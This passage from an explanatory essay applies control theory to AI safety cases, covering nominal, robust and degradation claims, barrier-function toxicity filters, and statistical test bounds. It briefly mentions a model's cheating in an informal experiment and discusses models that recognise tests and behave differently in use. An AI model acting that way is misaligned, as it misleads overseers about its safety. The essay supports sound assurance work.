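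The example also fails mathematically when there is more than one weight and noise affects each independently. If the score is the sum of two weights, noise that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, so measurements of the score cannot reveal it. The error in the estimated weights then grows without limit, and the equation for the steady-state filter has no solution.

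Critics object that language models are too complex for control theory. Perrier points out that robust and stochastic control are designed for uncertain systems. However, these methods require a bound on the uncertainty or a probability distribution, and either is hard to find for a language model.

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a robust guarantee because it defines robustness over a stated set of conditions. For a system that detects objects on the road, the conditions might be sensor noise and sensor drift, each between a lower and an upper limit. The system is robust if the relationship between its inputs and outputs is the same under all these conditions.

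Stating the limits lets engineers test and monitor them, but requiring the relationship to stay exactly the same is a poor criterion for robustness. If the input is the image the network receives, a fixed network always treats a given image in the same way, so it counts as robust even if it misses many pedestrians when the image is noisy. If the input is the scene in front of the camera, the network fails the criterion when its reported confidence changes even slightly. A control engineer would require only that the important property still holds, for example that the system detects every pedestrian within 50 metres.

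Their classification of AI systems by memory is more useful in practice. They class the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, as a system without internal memory, because its response depends only on the current input and not on earlier use. Testers can therefore examine one input at a time. By the same reasoning, an agent that saves notes and reads them later has memory, so its testers need to consider sequences of inputs.

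### Keeping generated text inside a margin

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) proves a guarantee for a simplified language model. It uses barrier functions and builds on an earlier method by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada that also uses them.

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Singh and colleagues treat the passage through the layers as continuous time, so that each token becomes a point moving over a curved surface. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, which must stay below a threshold γ. The barrier function is the distance left before the threshold:

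h = γ − score.

A safety filter adjusts the first token, which influences the last one through the model's attention. The earlier filter keeps h at or above zero, so the score can come arbitrarily close to the threshold. The new filter keeps h above a chosen margin and raises it whenever it falls below a higher target. In the experiments, the threshold was 0.5, the margin 0.1 and the target 0.3. With these settings, when h is 0.2, the filter raises it by at least 0.115 per unit of time.

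Under the theorem, h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. If h starts at 0.2, it stays at 0.2 or above. The filter acts on h only indirectly, just as a driver can use the pedals to change a car's speed but cannot change its position at once. The theorem therefore covers a start at 0.2 only if h is already rising at the required rate.

The guarantee holds only while the state is in a region where the filter can influence the score. This region must exclude the area around every point where the score's slope is zero, including the points with the lowest toxicity. A trajectory could therefore leave the region and lose the guarantee by becoming very safe. The theorem does not show that the state stays in the region. Near the zero-slope points, the filter may also need extremely large inputs, which the theorem does not limit.

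The guarantee is nominal because it assumes no disturbances, even though it includes a margin. Singh and colleagues also prove a robust version for disturbances that enter through the control channel, meaning errors in the adjustment to the first token. If the designer knows a bound on these errors and the filter allows for it in advance, h keeps the same lower limit. Otherwise, the guaranteed limit falls as the errors grow, and beyond a certain size there is no guarantee above the margin. The researchers also sketch an argument covering errors in the model of the layers themselves, but they claim no theorem.

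The measured quantity is the classifier's score, not the harm the text might do. The filter needs a smooth classifier, so a designer may have to replace the real one with an approximation. If their scores never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 for the approximation leaves at least 0.07 for the real classifier. Nobody has a similar bound on the difference between a classifier's score and human judgement.

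The experiments used a model with two tokens that move around a circle. The last token counts as safe if it is within 60° of a chosen direction, and the margin reduces this limit to about 53°. The experiments included 150 trials without disturbance and 40 with adversarially chosen disturbances of each size.

| Result | Earlier filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
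| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Entered the margin, no disturbance | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Entered the margin, disturbance up to 0.1 | not applicable | 42% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Typical size of the filter's input (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept the score much further from the threshold, but its inputs were about 56 times as large. Two of the 150 undisturbed trials entered the margin, which the theorem rules out for a filter that acts continuously. The simulated filter updated its input only at intervals, which Singh and colleagues consider a plausible cause but have not tested.

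In the trials with disturbance, the filter did not account for the errors in advance, so these trials did not test the stronger robust guarantee. The new filter did clearly better than the old one for disturbances up to 0.1, but for disturbances up to 0.2 the difference could easily be due to chance.

A real language model has separate layers instead of continuous time and usually picks each next token at random from a probability distribution. Singh and colleagues make no claim about such models and leave even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to future work.

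## Should safety cases separate nominal from robust claims?

Safety claims about real language models still rest mainly on tests, but developers could label each claim as nominal or robust, as a control engineer would. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Developers gather the evidence for a safety claim under particular conditions.
2. Real use departs from those conditions.
3. Success under the tested conditions does not by itself limit what a small departure can do.
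4. For some departures, testers can name a set and measure how the system behaves as the departures grow.

If these points are true, developers should state which departures from the nominal conditions, meaning the test conditions, each safety claim covers and how safety declines beyond those departures. Besides nominal and robust claims, developers could make a *degradation claim*, which would bound how much less safe the system becomes as departures grow, as input-to-state safety does for a controller.

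People disagree about how much differences between test conditions and actual use matter, but few would dispute that they exist. Ullrich and colleagues expect slight differences between training and use in any physical system, because of signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration.

### What 3,000 successful tests establish

Suppose an AI system answers customers' emails for a bank, and fails if it reveals one customer's data to another. Testers draw 3,000 emails independently and at random from last month's, and the system answers them all without failing. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 successes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

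This claim applies only to emails like last month's. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe similar conditions for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Their model treats each decision as an independent draw from a stable pattern of use, within a fixed "operational slice". One slice might be junctions with traffic lights on dry city streets by day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. At 16 metres per second the car is in a different slice. They also show that recording failures without their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors use the record cautiously. From such a record, assessors could not tell a monitor that brakes for no reason from one that fails to brake.

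The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 emails were 300 emails in ten wordings each, and the system always treated all ten wordings of an email alike, the testers would have only 300 independent results and the bound would be 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives conservative bounds for tests that may be related.

A system with a true failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. Testers who want to allow some failures need a larger sample. Measuring a rate of about 0.05% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 7,700 tests, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

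Now suppose that customers begin to send attachments with 5% of their emails, and the tests included none. The system might fail on every one of these, so the bound for all emails becomes

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

For a million emails, the limit rises from 1,000 disclosures to 51,000. The actual number may not have risen, but the tests cannot rule out the increase.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a less pessimistic method. It divides inputs into classes, estimates the failure probability of each class as 1/(t + 2) after t tests without a failure, and weights these estimates by how often each class occurs. An untested class gets a probability of 1/2, which reflects only a lack of evidence. For the bank, the estimated failure probability across all emails is about 2.5%, nearly all of it from the attachments.

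Once the testers know about the attachments, they can cover them with little extra testing. If the system also handles 158 emails with attachments without a failure, the sample matches the new mix and the bound returns to about 0.1%. A departure that nobody has noticed is harder to deal with.

More generally, if a share s of the emails is of untested kinds, and the system treats the other emails as before, the failure rate is at most

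0.1% + s.

This is already a degradation claim, and it holds however badly the system handles the new emails. To keep the failure rate below 1%, the bank would have to keep s below about 0.9%.

### Whether small departures have small effects

By this bound, success in tests limits the effect of a departure that changes only a few inputs. But a departure can also be small because it changes *every* input slightly, for example if the bank adds one sentence to the system's standing instructions. Then s is 100% and the bound is useless. One sentence can have a large effect, as the informal experiment on Fable 5.2's cheating suggested. The premise that success in tests does not limit what a small departure can do is therefore true of slight changes to many inputs, and the argument should rely on it only for those.

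Safety analysts raised the same problem for other systems. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* warns that showing the nominal state is safe is not enough, because other probable inputs may be unsafe. One of its remedies is to show that every point near the nominal state is safe too. For simplicity, it assumes that the model is not chaotic around that state. A safety case for a language model would need evidence for this assumption.

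A clearer example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that caused overdoses, several of which killed patients. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, modelled it together with the nurse who operates it. In the model, the nurse selects X-rays or electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires the beam. The machine must never fire X-rays unless a component called the flattener is in place.

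A standard check proves that the Therac-25 and a related machine, the Therac-20, both have this property as long as the nurse follows the sequence. The nominal claims for the two machines are therefore identical and can't reveal how they differ. The researchers then calculated which departures from the sequence each machine tolerates. The Therac-25 tolerates some, such as pressing "enter" repeatedly, but strictly fewer than the Therac-20. Comparing the two exposed a critical software bug, and when the researchers fixed it in the model, the Therac-25 became as robust as the Therac-20.

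On the other hand, many nominal designs turn out to be robust, such as LQR controllers with full measurement and the predictive controller that Kuntz and Rawlings studied. A developer might reasonably hope that language models will too.

Control theorists can explain why these designs are robust, but their explanations do not transfer easily to AI systems. A continuous control law makes a predictive controller robust to small enough disturbances. Text changes by at least one token at a time, so a similar theorem might not cover a change of even one word. Feedback can also provide robustness, but while an AI agent can use it to notice and correct a mistake, the agent can also build on the mistake for the rest of the task.

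Without such a theorem, the expectation needs empirical support. Testers could make many slight changes to the conditions for several versions of a model and check whether failures increase only gradually. A long record of gradual increases would justify some confidence about ordinary changes, but much less about changes that an attacker has searched for. Ullrich and colleagues note that even minor changes in the distribution of data can have large effects on learned systems, so testers should not assume that failures will increase gradually.

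### Naming and measuring departures

Testers have no agreed measure of distance between two prompts, or between two environments in which an agent works. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction, while rewriting the whole instruction may leave its meaning unchanged. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) gives a complete definition of robustness, which requires an engineer to choose how to measure the disturbance and the change in behaviour, how large each may be, and when these limits apply. These choices are manageable for the paper's example, a program that controls tanks, but every one of them is open to dispute for a conversation.

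A disturbance set can be defined without a distance, however. Meira-Góes and colleagues compare sets of departures by inclusion, so one set is larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. The bank could do the same, and count a system that is safe for emails in English and French as more robust than one that is safe only for emails in English. But inclusion cannot rank a system that handles French against one that handles attachments, and it gives no numerical margin.

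Calculating the tolerated departures also requires a finite model of the environment. That environment might be a nurse at a keyboard, who has few possible actions, or someone writing an email, who has an enormous number. The number of sets of departures grows exponentially with the size of the model, so Meira-Góes and colleagues use a method from controller synthesis instead of trying each set. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses the same definition, which lets engineers exclude physically impossible departures.

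Testers can also define a set of *distributions*. Liu and colleagues describe distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that minimises the error for the worst distribution in a chosen set. The same idea works for tests. Suppose the bank's emails fall into ten kinds, and the system passes 300 independent tests of each without a failure. If any kind had a failure rate of 1%, the system would have just under a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests of that kind. The testers can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1% for *every* mix of the ten kinds.

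The same 3,000 tests support a bound of 0.1% if all ten kinds are equally common, but only 1% if the bound must hold for every mix of kinds. To get 0.1% for every mix, the testers would need 3,000 tests of each kind, or 30,000 in total.

Even this larger sample would not show how often the system would fail against an attacker. The system might fail on only one attachment in 10,000, but an attacker who finds that attachment can send it every time. The attacker can also study the safeguard first. The opponent in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability has the same advantage, but a robust claim is still possible there because the disturbance set limits what the opponent can do. An email has a maximum length, but no one knows a similarly useful limit on what its text can make a model do.

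Testers can instead limit the attacker's time (as in the tests for universal jailbreaks), number of attempts, or access to the model. But a claim about ten hours of attacks depends on who the attackers were.

A model that recognises tests causes a further difficulty, because the size of the departure then depends on the model. Suppose two models receive the same 3,000 test emails, and only one can tell them from real ones. Moving from testing to use changes the conditions only for that model. The testers therefore cannot settle the disturbance set until they know which cues the model notices, and a new version may notice others. They can measure how behaviour changes when they vary the cues they know about, but this misses any cues they have not thought of.

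So testers can name and measure some departures, such as changes in the mix of known emails, the language or how often tools fail. They can measure only part of the departure when someone attacks the system or the model recognizes a test.

### Assumptions and defeaters

A critic might object that safety cases already record their conditions. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most commonly make conditional claims. Their classification includes both claims that hold only within stated operating limits and "envelope-constrained" claims, which require the system to switch to a safe state when it leaves its validated range.

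An assumption states what must hold, but usually not how much violation the system tolerates. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) explains that a specification of this form therefore gives no information about whether the guarantee holds once the environment violates the assumption. Suppose the bank's safety case assumes that no email has an attachment. After the first attachment arrives, the case supports no conclusion about any email, including those without attachments.

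*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) reports that controllers generated automatically from such specifications sometimes stop doing anything useful after a single violation. It proposes requiring that finitely many environment failures cause only finitely many system failures. This requirement is too weak for a safety case because it allows any finite number of system failures, even a million disclosures.

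*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) fills the gap by changing the logic itself. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing behaviour over time, and this version has more than two truth values. A requirement that a condition always holds can therefore fail slightly, if the condition is broken only for a limited time, or completely, if it never holds. In this logic, a small violation of an assumption may cause only a small violation of the guarantee.

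*Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) draws a distinction close to the one between robust and degradation claims. A controller with "hard" robustness keeps its guarantee when engineers weaken the assumptions in a specified way, while one with "soft" robustness keeps the guarantee as far as possible, whatever happens. In the paper's case studies, controllers benefited from having both.

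Defeaters do not fill the gap either. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize defeaters by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would reduce confidence in the case, and how much work it would take to resolve. This is a sensible way to plan the work, but it assesses the loss of confidence in the case rather than the increase in the failure rate. A defeater such as "customers may send attachments" does not specify whether a 5% rate of attachments would be tolerable.

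The critic is right that the existing notation is sufficient. A developer can make a robust claim without labelling it as one, by writing "at most 5% of emails have attachments" as an assumption. A separate label adds nothing to the logic, but it helps a reviewer notice when a safety case has only nominal claims and ask about the missing robust ones.

Some guidance already requires this separation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, requires developers to set both performance and robustness requirements, and its standard argument has a separate claim for each. It defines robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to it, including those from flooded roads and failed sensors. In its examples, one performance requirement is to detect people with an accuracy of at least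 0.93, and a corresponding robustness requirement is to identify a person in any pose.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) goes further for an autonomous system that relies on images. The system's developers must name the conditions that require robustness and decide what level is sufficient. They list sensor noise, bad weather, dust on the lens and several others, and treat deliberate attacks separately. They also need a strategy for finding harmful conditions not yet on the list. These examples show that the division is workable for cameras, where engineers can add noise or dim the light by a known amount, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for conversations.

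### The claim rewritten

"The system does not disclose customers' data" could become three claims, each with different evidence. All the failure rates below have 95% confidence.

| Type | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | With last month's mix of emails, this version of the model and these tools, at most 0.1% of emails lead to a disclosure | 3,000 independent random emails without a failure, and evidence that the model behaves in tests as it does in use |
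| Robust | With any mix of the ten listed kinds of email, the rate is at most 1% | 300 independent tests of each kind without a failure, with emails that represent the whole of each kind |
| Degradation | If a share s of the emails is of other kinds, the rate is at most 1% + s, and the bank switches the system off before s exceeds 2% | A tested way to detect other kinds of email, and evidence that the switch works in time |

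The first two claims need separate samples unless last month's emails were spread evenly over the ten kinds. Together, the robust and degradation claims limit the failure rate to about 3% while the system runs. That limit depends on how well the bank can measure s. If its detector misses a quarter of the unlisted emails, a measured s of 1.5% means a true s of 2%, so the bank must switch the system off when the measured value reaches 1.5%.

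The third claim also requires monitoring the system after release, which many safety cases leave out. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring and action during use.

None of the three claims covers deliberate attacks. The developer could add a claim that skilled testers found no successful attack in a stated number of hours, or state that it makes no claim about attacks. The developer would also need a different measure if some disclosures were far worse than others, because a failure rate counts them equally.

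### The cost of demanding robust claims

If regulators accepted only robust claims, many developers would have nothing useful to submit. Others might choose a trivial disturbance set. The bank, for example, could truthfully call its system robust to spelling mistakes while leaving attachments out of the set. The label "robust" could then reassure people more than the evidence justifies, so nobody should use it without naming the disturbance set.

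This is a version of an older criticism, reported in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review. Feakins and colleagues discuss "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its authors already wanted to conclude. They also report an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A new label would make these problems worse if it took time away from testing, but it would help if it led the bank to test attachments.

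The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for robustness without demanding it everywhere. A 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* first requires operators to analyse a defined range of faults that the plant must withstand. Operators should then show that a small change in one of the analysis's assumptions would not cause a disproportionate increase in harm (a "cliff edge effect"). Operators of the most hazardous plants also analyse severe accidents, in case the fault analysis is wrong or an event is worse than it allowed for.

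The requirements depend on the risk. Operators can use less conservative assumptions for very rare events, especially those expected less than once in 100,000 years, and the draft accepts that severe accident analysis is disproportionate for some facilities. An AI regulator could likewise accept a nominal claim for a system that writes advertisements and require more for one that handles bank accounts. But AI testers would usually have to measure effects that nuclear engineers, like aircraft engineers, can often calculate.

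Aviation has another way to limit the work a robust claim requires. Under *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a function approved for one airport may need new approval before an operator uses it at another. The applicant rechecks the data and the limits of the operating domain, but can reuse parts of the earlier work. This replaces one broad robust claim with a series of narrower ones. The approach suits deliberate changes, such as a new model version or tool, but not changes that users make without telling anyone, such as starting to send attachments.

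When a single failure could be catastrophic, even a good statistical claim may be inadequate. To show that fewer than one request in a million causes a failure, testers would need about three million independent tests with no failures, and the share of untested inputs would also have to be below one in a million. A developer can sometimes make a much stronger claim by restricting what the system can reach. Lee and colleagues call such claims "access-limited". For example, if the bank's system can open only the records of the customer who sent the email, it cannot look up anyone else's data, whatever the email contains.

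This claim is robust to every possible text and needs no measure of distance between prompts. It still requires that the access-control software works, that the sender is the customer, and that the model did not memorise other customers' data during training. Engineers have established methods for checking the first two conditions, and the bank can ensure the third by keeping customers' data out of the training set.
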